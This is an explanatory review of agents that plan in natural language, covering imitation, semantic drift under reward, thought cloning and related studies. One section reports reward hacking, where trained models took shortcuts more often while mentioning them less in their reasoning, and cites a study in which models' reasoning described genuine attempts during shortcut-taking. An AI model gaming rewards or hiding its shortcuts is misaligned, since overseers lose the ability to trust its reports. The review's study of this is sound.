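| Put down | 15 | 42 | 48 | 45 |
| Clean | 16 | 15 | 56 | 68 |
| Cool | 33 | 69 | 75 | 82 |
| Heat | 64 | 58 | 74 | 75 |
| Slice | 25 | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| Switch on or off | 13 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 25 | 39 | 50 | 53 |

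Removing nine tenths of the annotations lowered (SL)³'s score by only three points. The unsegmented agent had all of the annotations but scored 14 points below (SL)³ with the same data, so much of the benefit came from dividing the work and giving the executor one subtask at a time.

An earlier version of the paper, by Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), also lists three instruction-following models that received correct instructions during the test. With navigation excluded, these models scored 49%, 49% and 63%, compared with 56% for (SL)³ with a tenth of the annotations. So on single subtasks, an agent that wrote its own instructions scored in the same range as models that people instructed.

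The unannotated recordings helped less than the method's design might suggest. On a stricter test, which counted a subtask only if the predicted actions matched the demonstrator's exactly, (SL)³ scored 56% and a version trained only on the 2,000 annotated demonstrations scored 52%. Starting from random weights instead of a pretrained language model lowered the score to 49%. Supplying the true subtask boundaries raised the score from 56% to 65%, so segmentation errors were still lowering it by nine points.

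Another experiment shows why the flat clone did poorly. Most of a demonstration is walking. When Sharma and colleagues replaced each walk with a single jump to the right place, the average demonstration shrank from 50 actions to nine, and the language plan lost almost all of its advantage. The flat clone scored 53.6%, the unsegmented agent 56.7% and (SL)³ 55.6%. The plan had mainly helped by separating short manipulations from the long walks around them, and marking the end of each walk in the recording might have given much of the same benefit.

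The flat clone, the unsegmented agent and (SL)³ with a tenth of the annotations all completed 0.0% of chores from start to finish, because they could not find their way around. Since the subtasks were written in text, and navigation subtasks began with a word such as "Find", Sharma and colleagues could send those to another program and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. With the navigation module of HLSM, an existing household agent, (SL)³ completed 15.5% of chores, compared with 17.2% for HLSM itself. With a navigator that had full knowledge of the rooms, it completed 40.4%.

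They also tried the planner on a handful of goals unlike those in training. It produced a sensible plan for "slice a heated apple", although objects in the training data were only heated after slicing. For a goal involving a carrot, which was not in the training data, it first wrote "Find the lettuce" and then referred to the carrot correctly. It handled "scrub" but not "squash", skipped steps in very long plans, and planned to slice a bowl when told to. These examples test only planning, because the executor could not yet act on plans with new objects.

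### Reward for one part, human words for the other

Imitation limits a planner to the kinds of instructions people gave to other people. A clumsy executor might need different instructions to do good work. Training with reward can teach the planner to give them, as long as the words keep a meaning the executor understands.

In *Ask Your Humans*, Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020) trained an agent to craft objects, such as a diamond pickaxe, in a five-by-five grid world. The agent first imitated 5,601 human games, which covered 14 tasks and included 35,901 instructions. The executor then practised for a reward given only when the object was complete, while the planner's weights stayed fixed. When they let the reward change the planner too, its language became distorted. On 35 unseen tasks, the agent did better on average than the alternatives, including a flat agent trained with the same imitation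 and practice but no instructions. However, the executor received the planner's internal state after the last word instead of the sentence itself, and that state may carry information that the words do not.

Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, did the reverse, fixing the executor and rewarding the planner. In their simulated 3D world, an agent has to reach a golden apple behind a gate, which opens when the agent places an object of the right colour on a sensor. The agent cannot try every object, because the objects and sensors are on different levels. The two hard tasks have several objects, and the sensor's colour is not visible from the start, so the agent has to look around before it picks up an object.

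The data again came from pairs of people. A "Setter" gave instructions by chat, and a "Solver" controlled the character. The executor learned to imitate Solvers on a wide range of instructions, and its weights then stayed fixed. The planner saw the camera images and issued an instruction every eight time steps. Its loss had two parts:

L = w_BC · L_BC + w_RL · L_RL

The imitation loss L_BC makes the Setter's instructions more probable. The reinforcement loss L_RL raises the probability of instructions that led to more reward than expected, and the weights w set the balance between the two losses. Ahuja and colleagues describe this as soft supervision, in which human language guides the planner towards sensible subgoals but the planner can depart from what a Setter would have said if something else works better. The executor was trained on human instructions and stays fixed, so an instruction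 is useful only if the executor responds to it properly. This prevents the two parts from developing a private code.

The baseline, a flat agent, was stronger than the one in MiniRTS. It had the same architecture as the planner but produced movements directly at every time step. It imitated the Solver's movements, learned from reward, and was trained to predict the Setter's instructions. In Ahuja and colleagues' learning curves, the two-part agent learned all four tasks, while the flat agent learned only the two easy ones, and more slowly. Training the flat agent to predict instructions did not close this gap, and neither raising the weight on that prediction from 1 to 5 nor dropping it to 0 helped.

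The planner and the flat agent still differ in more than language. Over 400 time steps, the planner makes 50 decisions and the flat agent makes 400, so the planner can learn much more easily which decision earned the reward. The study includes no planner that issues learned codes instead of words at the same pace, so it is stronger evidence for giving orders at intervals than for giving them in words.

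The planner needed both the imitation loss and the reward loss. With only one, it learned none of the tasks in the time allowed. When one loss outweighed the other by 1,000 to 1, it learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones. Imitation alone had been enough to beat a flat clone in MiniRTS. It may have failed here because the Setters' instructions did not suit this executor. In 80 recorded episodes, the planner used "Drop it" and general commands to move forward or back much more often in the hard tasks. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it was moving around to gather information and correcting the executor's errors, such as picking up the wrong object.

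### Instructions written by other models

By 2026, vision-language models were doing much of the annotation that people had done for these studies. *PDRVLA* (2026), which trains a robot policy, keeps the subtask labels that come with a dataset and uses Qwen3.8-27B to divide and describe the remaining recordings. *Cortex* (2026) starts from an ordered list of subtask names for each task and finds the boundaries between them with a recurrence much like the one in (SL)³.

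Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, had a model describe each segment of existing recordings in four ways: the movement, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm and the purpose of the step. The most helpful kind of description varied by task, so they ran the robot policy with each kind and trained a separate instructor to favour the kinds that had led to success. For tasks where every kind did worse than the plain task label, the instructor learned to write nothing. The robot starts moving with only the task label and receives the instructor's text once it is written.

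On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, the instructor raised the success rate by five percentage points over a policy trained and run without the extra descriptions. The resulting rate was within three points of that of an oracle that chose the best kind of description for each task. Both policies learned from the same images and movements, so the added text accounts for the gain, but the comparison does not show whether the text helped during training, at test time, or both.

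An experimenter can test the planner alone by keeping the executor and its training fixed. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) gave the same vision-language-action policy either the whole task at once or one step at a time, with a vision-language model choosing the steps. In five trials of a fruit-placing task, the policy placed 3 of 15 fruits on its own and 9 with a simple planner. It placed 12 with a planner that remembered earlier episodes, reasoned before giving an instruction and moved on only once a step had succeeded.

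## Do the words keep their meaning when reward trains the agent?

Imitation trains an agent to use words as people used them, but reward does not require this. If a planner and an executor both learn only from winning, they can win with any code they share, including one in which "build a swordsman" makes the executor build a spearman. Researchers call this loss of ordinary meaning during training semantic drift. Chen, Gupta and Marino saw their planner's language become distorted once reward could change it. Ahuja and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the executor's weights, but a fixed executor cannot improve on what it learned from people. Jacob and colleagues wanted reward to train both parts, so they first used a very small agent to work out when drift happens.

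### Two messages and two buttons

The planner sees a triangle or a square, each half of the time, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The reward is 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on the message.

Each part has one adjustable number. For the planner, θ_I is the probability of sending the right message. For the executor, θ_E is the probability of doing what the message says. The agent succeeds if both parts are right or both are wrong:

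P(success) = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

The second term lets the words drift from their ordinary meaning. If the planner always sends the wrong message and the executor always does the opposite of what it reads, the pair still earns the full reward.

Training moves each number in the direction that raises the reward, at a speed proportional to the slope. The paper's equations are

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½
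dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

(The slopes of the formula above are twice as large, which speeds up learning without changing where it ends.) The planner and executor adapt to each other. Correct messages increase reward when the executor usually obeys, but if the planner is usually wrong, disobeying it increases reward.

Adding the two equations shows which effect is stronger. The sum s = θ_I + θ_E − 1 changes at a rate equal to itself, so s(t) = s(0)·eᵗ, and θ_I + θ_E moves away from 1 in whichever direction it started. Subtracting the equations shows that the gap between the two numbers shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. If the starting values sum to less than 1, both numbers fall to 0 and the meaning is lost. Probabilities cannot go below 0, but once one number reaches 0, the equations still pull the other down.

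Suppose the planner starts at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. The executor already leans towards the ordinary meaning, but the sum is 0.9. The solution for the executor is

θ_E(t) = ½ − 0.05eᵗ + 0.15e⁻ᵗ

and it crosses one half when e²ᵗ = 3, at t ≈ 0.55.

| Time t | Planner sends the right message | Executor obeys | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
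| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the planner improves slightly, because the executor usually obeys. But the planner started further from one half than the executor did, so the executor falls below one half before the planner rises above it. Success rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

### A second task with the opposite reward

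Now add a second task in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own planner, and the two planners share one executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the planners send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. That is the right choice in the first task and the wrong one in the second. Averaging the reward over both tasks gives

dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)
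dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)
dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

If both planners start at 0.3, the first is wrong 70% of the time and the second is right 70% of the time, so their effects on the executor cancel. With the executor still at 0.6, training then raises θ₁ and lowers θ₂, as each task requires. Once θ₁ exceeds θ₂, the executor's number rises too, and it never drops below its starting value. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the executor starts above one half and the two planners start at the same value, however bad they are.

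Both conditions matter. If the executor starts below one half, the wrong meaning becomes permanent under the same equations, so the second task preserves a meaning the executor already has but does not supply one. If the planners start at 0.1 and 0.9, each is wrong 90% of the time in its own task. Both then push the executor towards disobedience, and under the equations it falls below one half.

The proof also covers only agents with one parameter each. The planner cannot send "push red" for everything, and the executor cannot relearn "red" while keeping "blue". The executor also cannot ignore the message and look only at the shape, as many real executors could. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they built into their agents the assumption that different messages should lead to different behaviour, and they leave more complex agents to future work.

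### Swordsmen and spearmen

They tested the idea with neural networks in MiniRTS, the war game in which Hu and colleagues had trained a planner and an executor by imitation. Starting from the imitation-trained agent, they trained both parts further against scripted opponents, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The planner still chose from the 500 most common human instructions, so its sentences stayed well formed and only their use could change.

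The multitask version had three tasks, which differed in how strong each type of soldier was against the others. In one, for instance, archers did extra damage to swordsmen. Each task had its own planner, but all the planners started from the same weights and shared one executor. The table gives the percentage of games won after 15,000 and 45,000 training games per task.

| Rules | Imitation only | Reward, one task | Reward, three tasks | One task, tripled | Three tasks, tripled |
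|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| Variant G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| Variant H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| Variant J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Training with reward beat imitation in every case, by at least 35 points. Multitask training usually added a little more, though under variant H it did worse than one-task training with either amount of practice. Jacob and colleagues describe multitask training as more sample-efficient, and it was, if we count games per set of rules. But a shared executor that trains on three tasks plays 45,000 games in total, as many as the one-task agent with tripled training. With that equal total, the one-task agent won more often under three of the four sets of rules. So multitask training saves games if someone needs agents for several tasks, but the saving is much less clear if they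 need only one.

A high win rate doesn't show that the words kept their meaning, as the signalling game demonstrated. The first test of drift therefore paired each executor with a planner it had never trained with. If an executor and its planner have developed a private code, the executor should do worse with a new planner's instructions. With the original imitation-trained planner, the one-task executor won 48.4% of games and the multitask executor 60.7%. The multitask executor also led by 13 to 15 percentage points in three game variants that neither executor had seen, where the planners had learned those variants by reward.

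Part of that lead comes from the multitask executor being better in general. When each executor used its own planner under the original rules, the multitask executor was already 10.8 points ahead, and with the imitation-trained planner it was 12.3 points ahead. The evidence is stronger after tripled training, when the lead was 3.7 points with their own planners and 8.0 with the imitation-trained one, so the change of planner hurt the one-task executor more. The multitask executor was also responding to its instructions, since in one unseen variant it won 88.3% of games with a planner trained for that variant and 33.2% with a random one.

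The second test looked at word meaning directly. The experimenters told the executors to build a named type of unit, counted how often they built a different type, and added up the mismatch probabilities over all types. An executor that always built the named type would score 0. The one-task executor scored 2.98 and the multitask executor 1.98. Multitask training removed about a third of the mismatches, but the remaining score is equivalent to getting two types of unit wrong every time. The comparison doesn't include a score for the executor before reward training, so some mismatches may be errors left over from imitation.

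Some words' meanings shifted more than others. In MiniRTS, spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that misread "swordsman" as "spearman" won more often, and training reinforced the mistake. A misreading could therefore earn more reward than the correct reading, unlike in the signalling game, where the ordinary and reversed meanings earn the same reward. Changing the rules from task to task may help words keep their meaning, because a misreading that wins games under one set of rules can lose them under another.

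Multitask training is one of several ways to keep the meanings of words stable. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common alternative, adding a supervised objective to the reward, much as Ahuja and colleagues did with their imitation loss. Designers can also accept that meanings will shift and keep checking them. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events, certifying the terms on which they rarely disagree, and limiting their reasoning to those terms. The agents repeat the test later to detect changes in meaning. The method reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models.

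### Reasoning that no reward scores

Large language models now learn to reason in a similar way. A model writes its reasoning z about a question x and then gives an answer y, and training rewards a correct answer whatever the reasoning looks like. The probability of an answer is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

This is the equation for a language plan, with reasoning in place of the plan and an answer in place of the action. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses it to prove that training with reward places no upper limit on how far a model's text can move from human language. Supervised training on written solutions does limit this drift, because the model has to stay close to the solutions it copies.

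Sullivan and Koller's "language drift" is broader than semantic drift. It measures how improbable the model makes the reasoning and answers that people would give, so it counts odd grammar and different answers as well as changed meanings. If people often get a question wrong and the model never does, the measure becomes infinite even if every word keeps its ordinary sense. This weakens another of their theorems, which states that limiting drift always limits the attainable reward. They note that the shift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that if the model gives a correct answer after reasoning that people would take to support a wrong one, that also amounts to a change in meaning.

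Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with reward or with written solutions, in five runs each. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after training with reward than after training on written solutions, even when the compared models were about equally accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had solved very few. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. However, with three models and one dataset, it is hard to separate the effect of the task's novelty from other differences between the models.

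One Llama example looks like semantic drift. In a problem about having a dog groomed, the reward-trained model used "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of the grooming. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were also worse than supervised runs at reading one another's reasoning, possibly because each run had developed its own writing habits. But the supervised runs had all copied the same solutions, which would make their reasoning easier for one another to read anyway.

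### When the text leaves something out

Words can keep their meaning while the text becomes a worse account of what the agent does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

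During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in mentions.

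The model wrote about shortcuts less often while taking them more often, but none of these figures is evidence that it gave its words new meanings. In MiniRTS, by contrast, the instruction still contained the word "swordsman", but the executor built something else. In the notation for a language plan, semantic drift in the executor changes p(a | m, o), which describes how it responds to a given text. A change in disclosure alters p(m | o, g), which describes what the model chooses to write, so that the text contains less information about the action.

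The two problems therefore need different checks. Giving an executor a new planner, or testing it word by word, can reveal a private code. An omission shows up only when somebody compares the text with the behaviour. Keeping the language ordinary does not ensure honest reporting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a penalty for moving too far from the original model still learned to take shortcuts, while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

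## Does imitating thoughts beat imitating actions alone?

Reward can distort an agent's language because it depends only on the outcome. Thought cloning, which Hu and Clune introduced in 2023, uses no reward and trains the agent to imitate recorded thoughts as well as actions. In a maze game, agents trained this way completed 96.2% of their missions, compared with 91.2% for agents that imitated actions alone. But the thoughts came from a program that could already solve the mazes, so the gain may come from the program's plan rather than from putting the plan in words.

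### One loss for thoughts, one for actions

The planner, which Hu and Clune call the thought generator, reads the mission m, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, and writes a thought th. The executor, or action generator, reads the mission, the observations so far and the current thought, and picks an action. Training minimises

L = Σₜ [ −α log π_planner(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log π_executor(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ) ]

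where the sum runs over the steps of a recording and α is 2, so the loss on thoughts counts double. Suppose the planner gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the executor gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8. The loss for that step is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.61. A small extra term discourages the executor from becoming too certain of any one action.

Both parts use a recurrent network as memory because the agent observes only a small part of the maze at a time. The executor is the flat clone's network plus an encoder for the thought. The executor also receives the mission, so the design does not force it to use the thought.

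### Thoughts from a hand-written solver

BabyAI is a grid world for training agents to follow instructions, and BossLevel is its hardest level. The maze has nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes and keys, with doors that may be closed or locked. The agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it, but not through walls or closed doors. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up, drop, and open or close a door. A mission combines up to four kinds of task: going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, and putting one object next to another. Words such as "then" and "after" may set the order of the tasks.

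BabyAI comes with a solver, a program that completes any mission using hand-coded rules and a running list of subgoals. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's current subgoal into English and recorded a million episodes. To imitate the messiness of human speech, they gave each step a 1% chance of starting a segment with a random thought and one to six random actions.

In one recording, the mission was to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key. These are some of its 213 steps:

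| Steps | Thought | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | pickup a key to complete PutNext mission | forward |
| 6 | pickup blue key to complete PutNext mission | pick up |
| 7–12 | explore unseen area | right |
| 13–14 | open green door to explore | open door |
| 30–38 | drop blue key to complete PutNext mission | drop |
| 135–137 | pickup green box to complete PutNext mission | left |
| 138–204 | open grey door to explore | open door |
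| 206–213 | pickup green key to complete pickup mission | pick up |

The green box at step 135 appears to be one of the random segments, since the mission doesn't involve a box. Each thought names a subgoal and usually its purpose, so "open green door to explore" is a different thought from one about opening the same door because the mission requires it. The thought changes only 23 times in the recording, so at about nine steps in ten the correct thought is the same as the one before.

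### Stuck on a blue box

Hu and Clune first used teacher forcing throughout training, so the agent always received the solver's thoughts in place of its own. It did well in training but often failed in tests. The *Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) describes a failure on a mission that involved taking a blue box and a green box to a purple door. At step 53 the agent wrote "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission", which was wrong at that point. It repeated this thought at every step until the episode ended at step 2,880.

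The agent had never seen a wrong thought in training, so it had not learned to abandon one. The repetition in the data probably made this worse, because a planner that always sees the solver's earlier thoughts can get most of its predictions right by copying the last one, but copying also preserves the planner's own mistakes.

A possible remedy is to train the agent on its own thoughts. When Hu and Clune tried this by switching from 100% teacher forcing to none in a single step, the agent began to write nonsense such as "open blue" and "pickup door door to complete", and it failed the same mission. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the planner had only ever continued correct text. After the switch, all of its input contained errors, which led to more errors.

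They then gradually lowered the share of teacher forcing from 100% to 0% during training. Early on, the agent saw a few of its own mistakes among mostly correct thoughts, and it saw more of its own thoughts as its writing improved. On the same mission, this agent made the same mistake at step 53, but at step 131 it gave up on the blue box and wrote "open grey door to explore", and it completed the mission at step 624. Hu and Clune say that the gradual schedule improved performance dramatically, but they illustrate the three schedules with single episodes rather than success rates.

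This training is more limited than DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner in situations the learner reached. The thoughts gradually became the agent's own, but the observations still came from the solver's recordings. The agent therefore practised recovering from a wrong thought, but not from the wrong place in the maze that the thought might have led to. The schedule also trained the executor to choose the solver's action when the thought was wrong, which may make it rely less on the text.

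### Five points over the flat clone

Hu and Clune trained each kind of agent five times and tested it on 512 new mazes. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Parameters, millions | Episodes, millions | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat clone | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2 ± 0.9 |
| Flat clone, doubled data | 20.6 | 2 | 91.4 ± 1.7 |
| Flat clone, larger network | 83.9 | 1 | 91.9 ± 2.1 |
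| Flat clone, larger network and doubled data | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7 ± 1.0 |
| Thought-cloning network, no loss on thoughts | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5 ± 12.4 |
| Thought cloning | 82.5 | 1 | 96.2 ± 0.8 |

Thought cloning reduced the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%. The larger flat clones test whether thought cloning did better only because its network had four times as many parameters. The doubled data tests whether the advantage came from learning from two labels per step when the flat clone learns from one. Both changes together raised the flat clone's success rate by only 1.5 points, so neither its size nor a shortage of demonstrations was the main reason it did worse. The extra million episodes, like the first million, did not record what the solver was trying to do at each step.

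The control without a loss on thoughts is less informative. Its planner passes a set of word scores to the executor instead of a sentence, and training adjusts those scores only through their effect on the actions. The plain flat clone scored 26 points higher with a quarter of the parameters, so this network was evidently hard to train without guidance for its middle layer. Beating this control shows that the loss on thoughts makes this particular network trainable, but not that a network with a well-trained middle layer of another kind would do worse.

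Hu and Clune report p = 0.008 for the comparison with the flat clone at the end of training. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs by success rate and ignores the size of the gaps. Ten runs can split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those put one group entirely above the other. If the method made no difference, every split would be equally likely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The reported value therefore means that every thought-cloning run beat every flat run. The comparison with the control that had no loss on thoughts also gave 0.008, although that gap was 31 points instead of five. The test accounts for luck in the random starting weights, but it cannot detect a systematic difference in how the two kinds of agent were trained.

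Hu and Clune trained the two agents with different settings. Thought cloning used batches of 180 examples and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while the flat clone followed earlier BabyAI work, with batches of 296 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was thus ten times higher for thought cloning. This matters most for their claim that thought cloning learns much faster, since a higher learning rate can speed up training without any thoughts. Training a flat clone with thought cloning's settings would show how much of the advantage remains.

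### Longer solutions and more complex missions

Hu and Clune then tested the agents on missions that training would rarely have produced, using two measures of difficulty. Behavioural difficulty is the number of actions in the solver's solution. Cognitive difficulty is scored from the mission itself, with one point for each object to go to or pick up, one for each door to open, two for each object to put next to another, and one for each constraint on the order. The mission with the green key scores 3, with two points for putting an object next to another, one for picking up an object, and none for order. The mission with the two boxes scores 6.

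Training missions took 84 steps on average (standard deviation 69) and had an average cognitive score of 2.7 (standard deviation 1.6). Hu and Clune count a mission as out of distribution if it takes more than 175 steps or scores at least 4. A score of 4 is less than one standard deviation above the mean, so the easiest of these missions were not very unusual. The most extreme groups took more than 425 steps or scored 9. The chance of generating a mission that long was below 0.0057%, or up to about 57 in a million episodes. The chance of generating one that scored 9 was below 0.016%, or up to about 160 in a million. All of the missions used familiar words, objects and types of room.

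Without further training, thought cloning beat the flat clone at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as missions moved away from the training distribution. Hu and Clune show the success rates in charts and report that all the differences were significant at p < 0.05. The growing lead could mean that a plan helps an agent keep track of a long task, but a lower error rate per step, whatever its cause, would also widen the lead on longer tasks. If one agent has a 1% chance of failing in every 100 steps and another has a 2% chance, their success rates differ by about one percentage point after 100 steps and almost five after 500.

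They also fine-tuned both agents for 15 passes over data from the harder missions. The thought-cloning agent again did better at every level except a cognitive score of 4, where both agents were nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, the harder missions are no longer out of distribution, so this test measures how well an agent learns from new demonstrations. Those demonstrations again gave the thought-cloning agent both the solver's thoughts and the solver's actions.

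The clearest result came from oracle plans, in which Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The executor then completed almost every mission, even at the highest difficulty levels. It had therefore learned the skills it needed, and the agent's remaining failures came mostly from its planner. Hu and Clune find this encouraging because more data on human thinking could improve the planner. The result also shows how much the solver's thoughts help the executor, since they correctly specify which object to approach or which door to open at each step.

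### The same kind of gain without words

The flat clone learned only from the solver's actions, while the thought-cloning agent also learned from the subgoals the solver was computing. Hu and Clune did not include an agent that learned the same subgoals as plain codes, such as subgoal 17 in place of "open red door to explore", so their results don't establish whether English mattered. They also had no flat clone that learned to predict the thoughts without acting on them.

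*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) had already shown that copying an expert's computation can help a great deal, even without natural language. The expert solved mazes with breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores outward from a starting point one step at a time. An agent trained to reproduce the steps of the search solved all the mazes with new layouts, while an agent trained only on the resulting moves solved none. In a task with a robot arm and camera images, an agent that learned the intermediate results of a scripted program succeeded 83.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best previous method.

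Gu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, built a version of thought cloning that comes closer to the missing comparison. They had GPT-4o divide each task into four to ten subgoals and label every recorded situation with one of them. Each subgoal became a separate code. The planner chose a code and the executor acted on it. They tested this agent in two small grid worlds, one where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door, and another where it had to collect three to five objects in a fixed order. They also tested SDIL, which finds its own codes in the recordings without labels. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

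| Task | Demonstrations | Flat clone, % | Labelled codes, % | Unlabelled codes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 30 | 9 | 26 | 23 |
| Key and door | 100 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Key and door | 200 | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| Three objects | 200 | 26 | 44 | 43 |
| Three objects | 400 | 48 | 62 | 62 |
| Four objects | 500 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Five objects | 500 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| Five objects | 600 | 30 | 35 | 64 |

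With few demonstrations, the agent with labelled codes usually beat the flat clone by a wide margin, even though its codes had no parts in common. In several rows, codes the agent found itself did as well as the labelled ones. So an intermediate step can help an agent learn from limited data even when it contains no words. The advantage disappeared on the key-and-door task once there were 100 demonstrations, but an advantage remained in BossLevel after a million. BossLevel is far more complex, so a million may still be few for it.

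Gu and colleagues did not test an agent that used English subgoals, so words might have helped beyond what the labelled codes did. Words also had little room to help in their environments, because four to ten subgoals allow few new combinations. When they changed the order in which the agent had to collect three objects and supplied only ten demonstrations of the new order, the agent with labelled codes succeeded 8–13% of the time and the flat clone at most 1%. The codes for the individual objects still applied, but the planner had learned them in the original order.

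They also gave extra weight in training to actions taken when the subgoal changed, which helped more than the codes themselves. With 400 demonstrations of the three-object task, this weighting raised the success rate from 62% to 83%. Subgoal changes are rare and important, and a flat clone that treats every step alike learns little from them. In thought cloning, a change of thought marks the same moments, which may be one way the thoughts help.

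### One network that decides when to write

In *Think Before You Act*, Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023) independently trained agents on BabyAI with descriptions of the solver's subgoals, which they call captions. Their agent is a single transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that generates words and actions in one sequence. A caption appears in the training sequence only when the subgoal changes. At test time, the network generates one item at a time. If the item is a word, the network takes it as input and generates the next item. If it is an action, the agent carries it out and receives a new observation. The network's output therefore determines when the agent writes, whereas the thought-cloning agent produces a thought at every step.

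The flat clone used the same network and training, with the captions removed from the data. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Level | Training episodes | Flat clone, % | With captions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another | 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| One of four simple tasks | 500,000 | 97.9 | 96.4 |
| BossLevel | 1,000,000 | 73.6 | 85.2 |

Captions made no difference on the easiest level and slightly lowered the score on the second level. On BossLevel they added almost 12 points. Mezghani and colleagues suggest that captions help with long missions by dividing them into chunks that are easier to learn. But the flat clone's average on BossLevel has a standard error of 8.0 points, so the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The agent with captions also scored higher with every combination of network width and sequence length tested, and its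 results varied much less, with a standard error of 0.5.

The flat clone's score also depended heavily on the signal that tells a transformer where each item stands in the sequence. The clone scored 57.8% when the signal gave only the position within the current excerpt, and 73.6% when it gave the position in the whole episode. This change raised the score by about 16 points, more than the captions did.

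Hu and Clune's flat clone, which had no captions, reached 91.2% on the same level with the same number of episodes, six points above Mezghani and colleagues' agent with captions. Differences between networks can thus outweigh the effect of a language plan, so the smaller gain over the stronger flat clone is the better guide to what thoughts add. Hu and Clune list the caption agent as a larger network than theirs, with an estimated 124 million parameters. That estimate is for the standard GPT-2, but Mezghani and colleagues used a reduced version with four layers.

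### From solver to human speech

Hu and Clune designed thought cloning for large online collections of people talking while they act, such as narrated videos of computer games, and used the solver as a first test. People's thoughts would be harder to learn from, because a person may fall silent, talk about something else or explain a move after making it. Apart from the random segments, the solver's thoughts are always relevant and always match the current action.

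The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, an early attempt to collect human thoughts, two years before thought cloning. MIRI offered up to $1.2 million for text adventures annotated with the thoughts of the person running the game. The annotations had to help produce the story, not explain it afterwards. In one example, the person running the game notes that a shout in the distance came from a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that another character will recognise the voice but does not know about the zombie. The next passage of the story follows from those notes.

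The training plan resembled thought cloning. A language model would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and then the next passage from the story and that thought. MIRI wanted to see whether people could understand such a model better, and whether changing a thought would change the story in a controllable way.

The obstacle was writing the adventures. MIRI estimated that one adventure of 1,000 steps would contain about 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and take a skilled author two months to write. The 100 adventures it thought necessary would take about 20 author-years. By January 2022 it had accepted part of one adventure as an example. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the project had produced neither the dataset nor someone to build an organisation around it, and that the field had moved on.

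Recording people's spoken thoughts is cheaper than having them write their thoughts down, and software can now process the recordings. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud during the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They transcribed the speech automatically and turned it into graphs of the possibilities each person had considered. The graphs agreed moderately well with those that human coders produced.

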